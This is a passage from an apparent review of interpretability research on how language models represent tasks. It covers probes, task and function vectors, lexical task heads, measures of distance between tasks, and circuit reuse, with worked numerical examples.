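Li and colleagues also found signs of relations between tasks. In Gemma V3 27B, the state for giving one antonym was close to, but distinct from, the states for giving three antonyms and for giving an antonym followed by something else. This may partly reflect differences in the prompts' wording. A larger set of tasks with known components allows a better test.

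Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built such a set from puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Their generator combines a layout (which objects there are and where), a selector (which of them change) and an action (what happens to them). For example, a puzzle might have a hollow rectangle surrounded by markers, with the rule that objects inside the rectangle are recoloured. They generated 1,600 puzzles, 100 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "count".

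Researchers gave the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B three examples of a puzzle and recorded the activations at the last bracket of the third example. For each puzzle, they averaged the activations over eight different sets of examples and subtracted the average over all puzzles. To measure grouping by action, they compared each puzzle with one that has the same action and one with a different action. The separation score is the percentage of comparisons in which the puzzle with the same action is closer by cosine distance, where chance is 50%.

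In the early layers, the model's activations grouped puzzles mainly by layout. The score for action was 61.6% in layer 0 and peaked at 73.4% in layer 39, where layout scored 62.5%, concept 64.5% and selector 57.7%. Action remained the strongest grouping up to the last layer, where it scored 70.5%. Mondorf and colleagues found similar trends in Gemma-4-31B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-9B.

Puzzles with the same action may also look alike, which would raise the score even if the network didn't represent the action. To control for this, the researchers measured 30 visual features of each example, including grid size, the frequency of each colour and the number of changed cells. They compared a puzzle only with pairs of puzzles that had the same type of layout and similar visual features. The strictest version used only pairs in the most similar quarter. The score near the peak fell only from 73.4%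 to 71.6%, but it fell substantially in the early layers. The visual features alone gave a score of about 60% under the same matching.

This is good evidence that later layers contain information related to the action that these visual features don't capture. But the grouping is moderate, since about a quarter of the comparisons still go the wrong way. Other visual similarities may remain after the matching, because an action determines how the two grids of a pair differ. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational. They didn't change the activations to see whether the model would apply a different action.

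The grouping was stronger in VARC, a small network trained from scratch on the puzzles. VARC learns a separate list of numbers, called an embedding, for each puzzle. During testing it receives this embedding and a new grid, but no examples, so the embedding has to specify the rule. The embeddings had a separation score of 86.2% for action, and visual matching made almost no difference. In a two-dimensional plot, puzzles that extend the boundaries of objects formed one cluster, which split further by whether the objects were inside or outside a region. Although this split resembles a branch of a tree, the puzzles partly form a grid, like the memory and reversal tasks for recurrent networks, because the generator can combine many actions with several layouts and selectors. If a network's activations group puzzles mainly by action, that shows only that action has a larger effect on distances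 than the other dimensions do.

### Trees inside a single problem

A model can also represent a hierarchy that is part of the problem it is solving. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the shortest path between nodes of a small binary tree, in which each node above the bottom level has two children. They numbered the nodes randomly, so a node's position could not be inferred from its number. A node's depth is its number of steps from the root, and the distance between two nodes is the number of steps along the path connecting them. In a tree with two levels below the root, two children of the same node are 2 steps apart, while bottom-level nodes in different halves of the tree are 4 steps apart.

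The researchers recorded the activations at the node numbers in the model's final answer and reduced them to the ten directions with the most variation. They then trained a depth probe, which is an ordinary linear regression, and a distance probe, which learns a matrix B such that ‖Bx − By‖ is close to the tree distance between the nodes with activations x and y. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, both probes did much better than probes tested on shuffled nodes, especially around layers 25 to 35. They were also more accurate on problems the model solved.

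The researchers trained the probes on trees of depth 1 and 2. On trees of depth 3 and 4, the distance probe still worked well, but the depth probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.3 with the true depth. The signal was also weaker in school mathematics problems, for which another language model had inferred how the reasoning steps depended on one another. The correlations for these problems were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth.

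Dawes and colleagues also removed the six directions found by the two probes at layer 31. This reduced accuracy on the tree problems about as much as removing the six directions with the most variation over the model's whole response. Removing the six directions with the most variation among the node activations reduced it more. The experiment shows that accuracy depends on information in the probes' directions, but the drop may not be specific to hierarchy.

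All of these trees are hierarchies within a problem. The model does the same task every time, and the tree is part of the input. A model that represents such a tree may still represent its tasks as a flat list or a grid. Applying the same idea to tasks would require activations for many tasks and an independent measure of how far apart the tasks are.

### Measuring the distance between tasks

Such measures fall into several families. The simplest compares each task's average activations at a chosen layer, using cosine or Euclidean distance. This takes little compute, but it gives weight to differences that don't affect the output. For example, if two tasks have activations of (1, 0) and (1, 5), and later layers don't use the second number, the cosine distance is 0.80 even though the rest of the network processes the two tasks identically. The earlier example of the canary and the oak also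 showed that distances can change while the function stays the same.

Transfer measures ask how much practice on one task helps with another. For examples in a prompt, the distance from task A to task B can be

d(A, B) = 1 − [acc(B | A) − acc(B)] / [acc(B | B) − acc(B)],

where acc(B) is the accuracy on B without examples, and acc(B | A) is the accuracy on B after examples of A. If the accuracy on B is 20% without examples, 80% after examples of B and 50% after examples of A, the distance is 1 − 30/60 = 0.5. The same formula works for fine-tuning, with further training on A in place of examples. The distance from A to B can differ from the distance from B to A, which a tree can't represent without averaging the two. Transfer also depends on more than shared computation, as examples of A may help simply because they show the format of the answer.

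Gradient measures use the angle between the weight changes that would improve each task, as in the clustering by Michaud and colleagues.

Ablation measures compare which components the tasks need. The experimenter removes one component at a time and records how much each task suffers. This gives a list of numbers for each task, called a damage vector. If v and w are the damage vectors of two tasks, the distance between the tasks is

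d = 1 − (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖),

which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Here is an example with invented data for a model with four components, where each number is the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Task | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a country's capital | 8 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Name a country's currency | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
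| Give an antonym | 8 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

For the capital and currency tasks, the product v · w is 8·7 + 1·2 + 6·5 + 0·0 = 88. The vectors' lengths are √101 and √78, which multiply to 88.8, so the distance is 1 − 88/88.8, or about 0.01. The antonym task is about 0.40 from each of the other two. All tasks might need component 1, for example to read the format of the prompt, while component 3 might look up facts about countries and component 4 might find opposites.

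These distances depend strongly on which components are included. If component 1 were excluded, capital and antonym would have no component in common, and the distance between them would be 1. Including many components that every task needs makes all tasks look similar. Removing components one at a time can also hide shared computation when another component takes over for the removed one.

Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, addressed the second problem by testing every combination of removed units in one layer of a small network. The network predicts features of animals, and an input specifies which of 36 kinds of feature to predict. The researchers treated each kind as a task. The layer that represents the task has 24 units, so there are 2^24, or about 17 million, possible combinations, and the full analysis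 took nearly 100 GPU-hours. For each task, they gave more weight to the combinations that left accuracy high, then measured how much these weights differed between tasks.

The resulting distances had a correlation of 0.89 with cosine distances between the activations. A simpler measure, closer to the damage vectors above, compares how two tasks' accuracies vary over the same set of ablations. Its correlation with the cosine distances was only 0.50. Nam and colleagues conclude that their weighting is important for preserving the structure of the representations. But agreement with activation distances is a questionable standard for judging methods meant to correct those distances. These results show that reasonable measures can disagree even in a very simple network, so any claim about how tasks relate has to be stated together with the measure used.

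Distances between activations in a larger model may be even weaker evidence of what the tasks share. For 56 ordered pairs of tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, Cheng and Zhang found a correlation of only 0.31 between the similarity of the activations and how often they could replace one task with the other.

### When a clustering is evidence of a tree

Hierarchical clustering turns a table of distances into a tree. It joins the two closest items into a group, then keeps joining the two closest items or groups until everything is in one group. In the invented example, capital and currency join at a distance of 0.01, and antonym joins them at 0.40. This gives a two-level tree with the two tasks about countries on one branch.

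The algorithm would return a tree for any data, even random numbers. In the earlier grid of Delay and Memory tasks, if the distance between two tasks is the number of respects in which they differ, DelayPro is 1 from both DelayAnti and MemoryPro, and 2 from MemoryAnti. The algorithm has to break the tie, so it will pair the tasks either by memory or by direction, although neither tree fits the distances.

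The four-point condition, a standard mathematical test, would detect this. Four tasks can be split into two pairs in three ways, and for each split the test adds the distances within the two pairs. If the distances come from a tree, the two largest sums are equal. For the four tasks above, the sums are 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, so they don't fit any tree. With real measurements the two largest sums will never be exactly equal, so the experimenter has to check whether the difference is larger than the noise. The test needs at least four tasks, so the example with capitals, currencies and antonyms can't show that its tasks form a tree.

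An experimenter can also build the tree from half of the prompts and check how well it predicts the distances in the other half, compared with a grid or a set of unrelated clusters. Comparing the real data with shuffled data is a weaker test, because a better fit to the real distances shows only that the tasks have some structure, which could be a grid. A causal test would be more informative. If the tree is right, removing certain components should harm all the tasks on one branch and none of the others.

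The clustering method needs to be checked on data with a known answer. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) describes such a check for entities instead of tasks. The researchers trained two small language models further on text about a made-up taxonomy, then clustered the models' activations for its entities. For OLMo 2 1B, the clusters matched the taxonomy perfectly. Clustering the same model's activations from before this training didn't recover the taxonomy, so the match wasn't an artefact of the method.

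Preliminary evidence suggests that Gemma 2 2B uses nested groups of features for some related tasks. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) reports on questions about the class, order and family of 26 animals. For a given animal, the group of features involved in naming its class was generally part of the group for its order, which was part of the group for its family. The researchers left this result out of the main paper because the model made mistakes on the questions and steering with these features worked poorly. It is also unclear whether the nesting extends to tasks less alike than these questions about the same animal.

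### Intermediate results that a network represents but doesn't pass on

Probes can also look for the steps of an algorithm, which would show how a network does a task as well as which task it is doing. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested this on a task with an explicit formula. The network receives a number N, a base B and a position D, and has to give the digit at position D when N is written in base B. The answer is

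y = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and mod B means taking the remainder after division by B. For example, 205 in base 8 is 315, because 205 = 3·64 + 1·8 + 5. Positions count from the right, starting at 0, so for D = 1 the answer should be 1. The formula gives 205/8 = 25.6, which rounds down to 25, and 25 leaves a remainder of 1.

Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The networks got 99.83% of answers right on combinations of numbers and bases that weren't in the training data. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict each step of the formula. The table compares the best R², the share of variation that a probe explains, with that of a linear regression on N, B and D themselves.

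| Quantity | Best R² from activations | Where | R² from N, B and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | 1.00 | D token, layer 0 | 0.25 |
| N / B^D | 0.96 | D token, layer 2 | 0.50 |
| ⌊N / B^D⌋ | 0.96 | D token, layer 2 | 0.50 |
| answer | 0.94 | output, layer 9 | 0.33 |

The power appears first, then the quotient, and finally the answer, which is consistent with an algorithm that follows the formula step by step. But probes could also read the intermediate quantities from untrained networks, in some cases almost as well as from trained ones. Training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained network and a perfect score for B^D at layer 0, but at most about a third of the gap for the quotients at any layer.

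To find out what the networks use, Darade and Thorat blocked attention from the output positions to the D token. Blocking it in all layers reduced accuracy to 32%. Blocking it only in layers 0 and 1 reduced accuracy to 73%, while blocking it in layers 4 to 9 had almost no effect. The outputs therefore depend mainly on information that attention carries from the D token in the early layers.

The researchers then replaced what the outputs read from the D token with what they would have read in a different prompt, called the donor. Suppose the original prompt is for position 1 of 205 in base 8, where the correct answer is 1, and the donor has the same base and position but the number 300, where the answer is 5. If the D token passed on the quotient, the output should change to 5. But donors that differed only in N or only in B never changed the answer. When the donor differed only in D, the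 networks gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time.

B^D, N / B^D and the rounded quotient all failed the causal test on this route because each depends on B or N as well as D, and the outputs used only D from this token. The position D selects which digit to report, like a control bit in the parity problem. The networks pass D on to the outputs without first applying it to the number.

The networks seem to combine the three inputs only at the end. Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of attention routes sufficient for the task. The set they found uses about a fifth of the possible connections and still gets 93.4% of answers right. N, B and D reach the outputs along mostly separate paths in this set. They didn't work out how the output positions combine the three inputs, so the networks may still compute the quotient at those positions.

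## Changing the task by editing activations

To find out whether a model uses the task information that probes can read, researchers edit the activations and check whether the model does a different task. Li, Campbell and colleagues did this by copying the activation at the colon before the answer into a prompt without examples. Their test builds on the older task-vector and function-vector procedures.

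### Task vectors and function vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson published the first procedure in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, describe its steps:

1. Give the model a prompt with examples of a task, such as "small → big", followed by a query and a final arrow.
2. Save the residual-stream activation at the final arrow in one layer. This is the task vector.
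3. Run the model on a new query without examples, such as "fast →", and overwrite the activation at its arrow with the task vector.

If the model now answers "slow", the saved activation was enough to set up the task. Step 1 has to use a different query, because otherwise the activation might carry the answer itself. Hendel and colleagues found that a component of the activations at the arrow stayed largely the same across prompts for the same task. Inserting these activations recovered part of the behaviour that the examples normally produce.

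In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024), Todd, Li and colleagues instead built a task vector from the outputs of attention heads. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues describe the procedure in detail in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025). The experimenter first runs the model on prompts that it answers correctly and that contain examples of a task t, and averages each head j's output at the last token to get m_j(t).

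The next step is to find the heads that matter. The experimenter shuffles the answers in the examples, so that "hot: cold, tall: short" might become "hot: short, tall: cold", and the prompt no longer reveals the task. The model then runs on a shuffled prompt p, but with one head's output a_j replaced by its average from the intact prompts. The head's causal indirect effect is

CIE_j(p) = f(p | a_j := m_j(t))[y] − f(p)[y],

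where f(…)[y] is the probability that the model gives to the first token of the correct answer y. Averaging over the shuffled prompts P_t for each task, and then over the set T of all tasks, gives the head's average indirect effect:

AIE_j = (1/|T|) Σ_t (1/|P_t|) Σ_p CIE_j(p).

Suppose the replacement raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.02 to 0.10 on one prompt and from 0.04 to 0.08 on another. The head's effects are 0.08 and 0.04, so its average effect is 0.06.

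The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads, A:

v_t = Σ_{j ∈ A} m_j(t).

The set A is the same for every task, but the heads' average outputs differ between tasks, so each task has its own vector v_t. To test v_t, the experimenter adds it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, replacing h with h + v_t.

Todd and colleagues found that a small set of heads scored high across their tasks, and that adding the vector could make a model do the task in a different context or an empty one. They extracted these vectors from Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Later studies have applied the procedure to newer open-weight models.

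A task vector overwrites an activation, while a function vector is added to it, which may affect where each works. In experiments on GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B, Yanaka and Yamamoto found that task vectors tended to work better than function vectors in later layers. They suggest that overwriting a late activation can undo what earlier layers computed, but adding a vector to it can't.

### Induction heads and function vector heads

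Induction heads could also explain some in-context learning, but not all of it. They copy whatever followed the current token earlier in the prompt, and copying can't produce the answer "late" in "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", because that word isn't in the prompt.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads, which copy tokens, with function vector heads, which represent tasks. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* that Yin and Steinhardt found function vector heads were mainly responsible for performance with a few examples. According to *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), they also found that induction heads can develop into function vector heads during training.

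### Instructions and examples

A function vector might represent the task itself, or the task as one kind of prompt presents it. Davidson and colleagues tested this on about 50 simple tasks by extracting vectors from instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city", as well as from examples. For the instructions, they replaced the shuffled examples with text that didn't reveal the task but was about as long and as probable as the instruction, including ordinary prose and instructions for other tasks.

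The vectors from instructions worked, and in the best models they raised accuracy on prompts with neither instructions nor examples from below 20% to above 50%. But they came mostly from different heads than the vectors from examples. Of the 20 highest-scoring heads for instructions, only 7 were also among the top 20 for examples in the Llama-3.2-3B models, and only 4 in the Llama-3.1-8B models. Even an overlap of 4 is far more than chance, since two random sets of 20 from Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads would share about 0.4 on average.

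The individual heads also had smaller effects for instructions, which suggests that more of the network is involved in inferring a task from an instruction. Adding both vectors usually gave better accuracy than adding one. The two vectors might carry different information, but part of the benefit comes from a stronger edit, since adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well.

Post-training seems to matter more for vectors from instructions than for vectors from examples. In the OLMo 2 family, vectors from instructions became more effective after supervised fine-tuning and again after training on preferences, while vectors from examples already worked in the base model. When Davidson and colleagues added instruction vectors from fine-tuned models to the corresponding base models, three of the base models came close to the accuracy of the fine-tuned ones. Those base models could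 already use the representation but were worse at forming it from an instruction.

### The same task in different formats

Opiełka and colleagues used only examples but varied their format. They presented seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms and plurals, as open questions in English, open questions involving another language, and multiple-choice questions. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. A relation's function vector from open questions was nearly orthogonal to its vector from multiple-choice questions. Vectors from the same type of question, however, had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B, even across different relations.

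To find heads that represent the relation regardless of format, they compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts. A head scored high if its outputs were more similar for prompts about the same relation than for prompts about different relations. They summed the outputs of the highest-scoring heads and called the result a concept vector.

Few of these heads were among those with the largest causal effects. The top 20 of each ranking shared one head in Llama 3.1 8B, none in Llama 3.1 70B, four in Qwen 2.5 7B and one in Qwen 2.5 72B. The two groups do overlap somewhat, since the top 100 of each ranking in Llama 3.1 8B shared 28 heads, when about 10 would be expected by chance. But most heads have a causal effect near zero, so the order further down the causal ranking means little.

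The difference appears when the prompt also contains examples of another task. Opiełka and colleagues gave the models prompts that mixed three examples of one relation with two English-to-French translations. When the relation was antonyms and the query was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". They then added an antonym vector from each format. The table shows which tokens' probabilities rose most, in percentage points.

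| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open question, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open question, French | "su" and "dou", which begin French words for "sweet", +31 and +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector carried the format along with the relation. The concept vector led to the same answer each time, but it had almost no effect on a prompt without examples. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one that the prompt already contains.

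Orthogonal vectors can still have the same effect, since later layers may not use the differences between them. When the researchers patched activations from one format into another, they found the same function vector heads. These heads can therefore carry the task from one format to another, even though their outputs look very different in each.

### Heads whose output describes the task

Yang and colleagues looked for task representations that can be read as words. To predict a token, a language model multiplies its final activations by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies this matrix to an intermediate result, in this case the output of one attention head. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the output of head 25 in layer 16 gave high scores to "cities" and "towns" when the model had to name Japan's capital, and to "companies" and "firms" when it had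 to name the company behind a product. For antonyms, the outputs of other heads gave high scores to "opposite" and "reverse".

They call such heads lexical task heads. For each of 17 tasks, they wrote a list of words that describe it. A head qualifies if, for at least 10% of the prompts of a given style, at least one of its ten highest-scoring tokens is on the list. The rule is lenient, and the lists are a matter of judgement. But lists written by three other language models identified comparable heads, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of words.

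On average, instructions and examples shared 73% of a task's lexical task heads. One head produces "cities" even after "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", which doesn't contain the word. Copying can't explain that output, though it could explain the head's output after an instruction such as "The capital city of Japan is".

To see whether lexical task heads affect the answer, the researchers averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts for a task, multiplied the averages by a chosen factor and inserted them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Averages from instructions and from examples had similar effects. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect, even though the two tasks share some of these heads. The intervention recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so the heads are nearly sufficient for some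 tasks and play a small part in others.

### How the findings fit together

In Llama-3.1-8B, instructions and examples seem to use mostly different heads in one study and mostly the same heads in another. The results are compatible because the researchers selected heads in different ways. Yang and colleagues compared their lexical task heads with the top 20 function vector heads and found little overlap.

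| Kind of head | How researchers select it | Stability across prompts | Effect of adding its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector head | Large effect on the correct answer when patched alone | 4 to 7 of the top 20 shared between instructions and examples | Can start a task |
| Concept vector head | Similar outputs for the same relation in every format | Selected for stability | Mainly strengthens a task already in the prompt |
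| Lexical task head | Output decodes to words that describe the task | 73% shared between instructions and examples | Recovers 10% to 90% of performance |

The selection of function vector heads favours heads with large individual effects, so it can miss heads that matter as a group. Suppose one head raises the probability of the correct answer by 0.10, while 40 others raise it by 0.005 each. The first head would make the top 20 and the others might not, even though together they would add 0.20 if their effects added up.

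A head can also be active for two tasks but produce different outputs, as head 25 in layer 16 does for capitals and producers. And different heads could write the same information to the residual stream, where later layers would treat it alike. So the amount of overlap between heads doesn't establish whether instructions and examples lead to the same representation of the task. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a common representation that their method missed.

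These models probably represent a task in several places at once. Some heads carry it in a form tied to the prompt and have a strong effect on the output, while others carry it in a more general form and have a weaker effect. It is less clear how the two kinds of head are connected. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the general heads might detect the relation and the function vector heads apply it, or that the general heads might only be a backup. Their experiments don't decide between these possibilities.

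### When two tasks compete

A model may fail at a task it is able to do if it represents that task weakly. Yang and colleagues examined this with the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". The intended task is to name the producer, but the second example also fits "name the country", because the Hwasong-6 is a North Korean missile. The Bluesmobile is a car from the film *The Blues Brothers*, and the intended answer is Dodge, but the model predicted "America".

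An ideal Bayesian predictor that considered only these two tasks wouldn't make this mistake. Apple isn't a country, so the first example rules out the second task, however well the missile fits it. The prompt as a whole is clear, but the model fails to combine the parts correctly.

Yang and colleagues compared the model's internal activity on prompts that contain the misleading example and prompts that have a clear one, such as "Gmail: Google", in its place, keeping the number of examples and the queries the same. With the misleading example, fewer lexical task heads for naming the producer were active, and their outputs were weaker. The heads for naming the country were more active. This fits the idea that a competing task drowns out the right one, but it is a correlation, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

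The model showed a similar pattern when it had to pick a number from a pair. After the examples [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, it correctly picked the even number 94% of the time. After [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4, its accuracy was 0%. However, the second set of examples fits "pick the first number" just as well, so for a query such as [1, 6], answering 1 is as reasonable as answering 6. The experiment shows which task the model chooses when the examples support both equally, and the Bluesmobile prompt is a better example of an error.

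Even without a competing task, prompts that led to correct answers activated more lexical task heads, and activated them more strongly. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose together with the number or strength of these heads as the prompt included more examples. This could partly explain why a prompt's wording matters so much. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on antonyms differed by a factor of four between prompts that asked for the same thing.

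To test whether weak lexical task heads cause failures, the researchers took prompts that the model got wrong and replaced these heads' outputs with their average from successful prompts, multiplied by a chosen factor. Strengthening the heads this way corrected some of the model's answers, but not all. As the researchers strengthened the task heads, more of what they call retrieval heads, whose outputs decode to the answer itself, produced the correct answer, and with higher scores.

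This supports the idea that some heads represent the task and others then use it to select a fact about the subject. But the repair experiment used failed prompts in general, not the prompts with the misleading missile. It remains untested whether strengthening the producer heads, or weakening the country heads, would change the answer from "America" to "Dodge". The intervention also didn't fix every failure, so a weak task signal can't explain them all. The model might not know the fact, for example, or might fail in a later step.

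### How examples add up

The competing-task failure requires a model to hold more than one task at a time. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) had already shown that language models can carry out several tasks in parallel from one prompt, which they call task superposition. In the toy networks of Yan, Yang and Zhong, the activations were likewise a mixture of several task vectors, combined according to each task's probability.

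Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, asked how individual examples contribute to a function vector. Their main results are for Gemma 2 2B. They took the summed output of the function vector heads for a single prompt and compared it with what each example produces alone. To get the contribution v_i of example i, they blocked attention so that the last token could read only that example and the query. They then used regression to fit

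v ≈ w_1·v_1 + w_2·v_2 + … + w_n·v_n,

with the same weights w_i for a whole batch of prompts. The sum was close to the actual function vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. Adding the reconstructed vector to prompts without examples also recovered most of the original vector's effect on accuracy.

The output of the function vector heads is close to a weighted sum over the examples, so examples of different tasks could both affect it. This may help explain the Bluesmobile failure. A Bayesian predictor multiplies probabilities, so a single example with zero probability under a task rules that task out. But when a network adds vectors, "Siri: Apple" can eliminate the country task only if its contribution outweighs that of the missile example. This link is speculative, since the two studies used different models and heads.

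Wang and colleagues found that the sum still gives more weight to the informative examples. They built prompts in which about two-thirds of the examples fitted more than one task. "put: put", for instance, could mean either "give the past tense" or "repeat the word", while "go: went" fits only the first. In prompts with ten past-tense examples, three were unambiguous. Those three got 61% of the function vector heads' attention to examples in the intact model, but 32% when the examples couldn't exchange information, close to the 30% that an equal split would give them.

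An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each earlier position. The better they match, the more of the earlier position's value the head copies. When the researchers swapped keys between prompts, giving ambiguous examples the keys of unambiguous ones, the preference disappeared and attention mostly depended on position again.

Earlier examples can affect both how much attention a later example gets and what information the heads copy from it. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues measured the accuracy F that a function vector produces when its queries and keys, its values, both or neither come from the intact model. The contribution of queries and keys is

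φ_QK = ½[F(1, 0) − F(0, 0)] + ½[F(1, 1) − F(0, 1)],

where the first number in each bracket is 1 if queries and keys come from the intact model, and the second is 1 if values do. Suppose accuracy is 40% with neither, 60% with only queries and keys, 45% with only values and 70% with both. Then queries and keys contribute ½(20) + ½(25) = 22.5 points, and values contribute the other 7.5 points of the total gain. In the actual experiments, queries and keys usually contributed more, while the effect of values varied and was sometimes harmful. The model thus improves its task representation mainly by redirecting attention to better examples.

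In most ambiguous tasks, the examples determined which of them got the most attention. When the researchers replaced the examples with ones from an unrelated task before computing the attention query at the last token, attention shifted away from the unambiguous examples. Replacing the word the model had to answer mostly changed how much attention the examples got in total. The exception was capitalisation, where the word to be answered had more influence on which examples got attention.

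### Whether vectors combine

Todd and colleagues reported that some function vectors for simple tasks can be added and subtracted to make a vector for a more complex task. This is similar to arithmetic with word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

Yang and colleagues tested three two-step tasks, such as naming the capital of the country where a park is located. They identified lexical task heads for "country" and "capital" separately, then activated both sets. This recovered 12% to 50% of performance, so the heads for the two steps contribute to the combined task. This doesn't establish that adding any two vectors produces a combined task.

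Adding two task vectors at one layer also can't specify which task to do first, because a + b is the same as b + a. The order can change the answer. For example, reversing the word "table" and then taking the first letter gives "e", but taking the first letter and then reversing gives "t". The network would need some other way of representing the order, or the experimenter would have to insert the vectors at different layers.

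Negation is a useful test case because understanding a negated sentence takes more than one step. A reader has to find the negating word (the cue) and work out which part of the sentence it affects (the scope). In "I do not call customer service often", the cue is "not" and the scope is "call customer service often". Yanaka and Yamamoto tested whether GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B form a usable vector for each step. They used sentences from online reviews and scored the vectors only on those that the models got right with ten examples in the prompt.

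The best vectors reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J-6B and 80% in Qwen3-4B for finding the cue, but accuracy for finding the scope was between 0% and 50%. Answer length can't fully explain the gap, since the vectors also worked poorly when the models had to give only the last word of the scope. A harder relation between words may need information that doesn't fit into one vector at one position.

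With ten examples in the prompt, the models found the cue in 62% and 64% of all sentences, but a simple baseline got 65%, so the good result for the cue is less impressive than it looks. The models may therefore represent something like "copy the negative word" without representing what negation does. Yanaka and Yamamoto didn't combine the vectors for cue and scope, but their experiment shows that composition could fail because one of the parts is missing.

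### What these edits can establish

Most of these experiments use tasks with short, unique answers. The standard score for a head is its effect on the first token of the answer, so it may miss heads that matter later in a long response. In one experiment with longer outputs, Yang and colleagues identified heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose output decodes to "Python" or "JavaScript", and activated the Python heads while the model solved JavaScript problems. At a moderate strength, the model switched to Python 90% of the time. This changes the language of the code, but doesn't show that a vector can represent an algorithm for solving the problem.

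Adding a vector shows that it is sufficient to produce a behaviour under certain conditions, but researchers have to remove it to find out whether the model needs it. Wang and colleagues report that erasing the activations of function vector heads makes in-context learning collapse. The experiments on lexical task heads activate the heads but don't remove them. Ablation can understate a head's role, because other heads may take over from it.

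A vector can make a model perform a task even if the model wouldn't form that vector itself. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) kept the model's weights fixed and trained vectors by gradient descent to make the correct answer more probable. At every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, these vectors worked better than vectors extracted from activations. Adding them in early layers made the model at least as accurate as it is with examples in its prompt. They also had some effect in late layers, where extracted vectors usually fail.

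So the later layers may still be able to use a task vector even if an extracted one fails. A trained vector that works shows what the model can be made to do, but not how it normally represents the task. Yang, Cho and colleagues found that later layers transform the trained vectors in a largely linear way. These layers rotate a vector added early towards directions that favour words related to the task, and mostly just scale one added late. A late vector may therefore work partly by making certain answers more likely whatever the query is.

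Extracted vectors can have a similar problem if they are too strong. Researchers often try several strengths and layers and report the best result. In the code experiment, multiplying the average output of the Python heads by 1 left the model writing JavaScript. With a factor of 6, it wrote Python in one example, but inside JavaScript comments. With a factor of 10, it repeated "Python". If the heads never reach six times their average output on ordinary prompts, the intervention doesn't show how the model chooses a language without the edit. A better test would measure the range of outputs on ordinary prompts and keep the edit within it.

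## Tracing which components and algorithms large models use

Adding a vector can make a model switch tasks, but this doesn't show what the model then computes. To find out, researchers trace the circuit behind an answer, meaning the components that produce it and how they affect one another. A large model does too many tasks to study each one separately, so this work is more useful the more of a circuit the model reuses for other tasks.

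### One circuit for two tasks

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared how GPT-2 Medium, now a very old model, performs two tasks. In the first, the model completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to". In the second, the prompt gives a worked example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

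The researchers used path patching, a selective form of activation patching. It replaces one attention head's output with its output on a different prompt, but lets the change reach only a chosen later component. This isolates the head's direct effect on that component. The researchers started with the heads that directly affect the answer and worked backwards.

For the sentence about Anna and Tom, the circuit has three steps. Some heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice. Inhibition heads use this to direct later heads' attention away from "Tom". Mover heads then copy the name they attend to, which is now "Anna". In the colour task, many of the same heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice, but here the repetition marks where to look rather than what to ignore. Content gatherer heads then collect information from the question, which directs the mover heads towards "blue".

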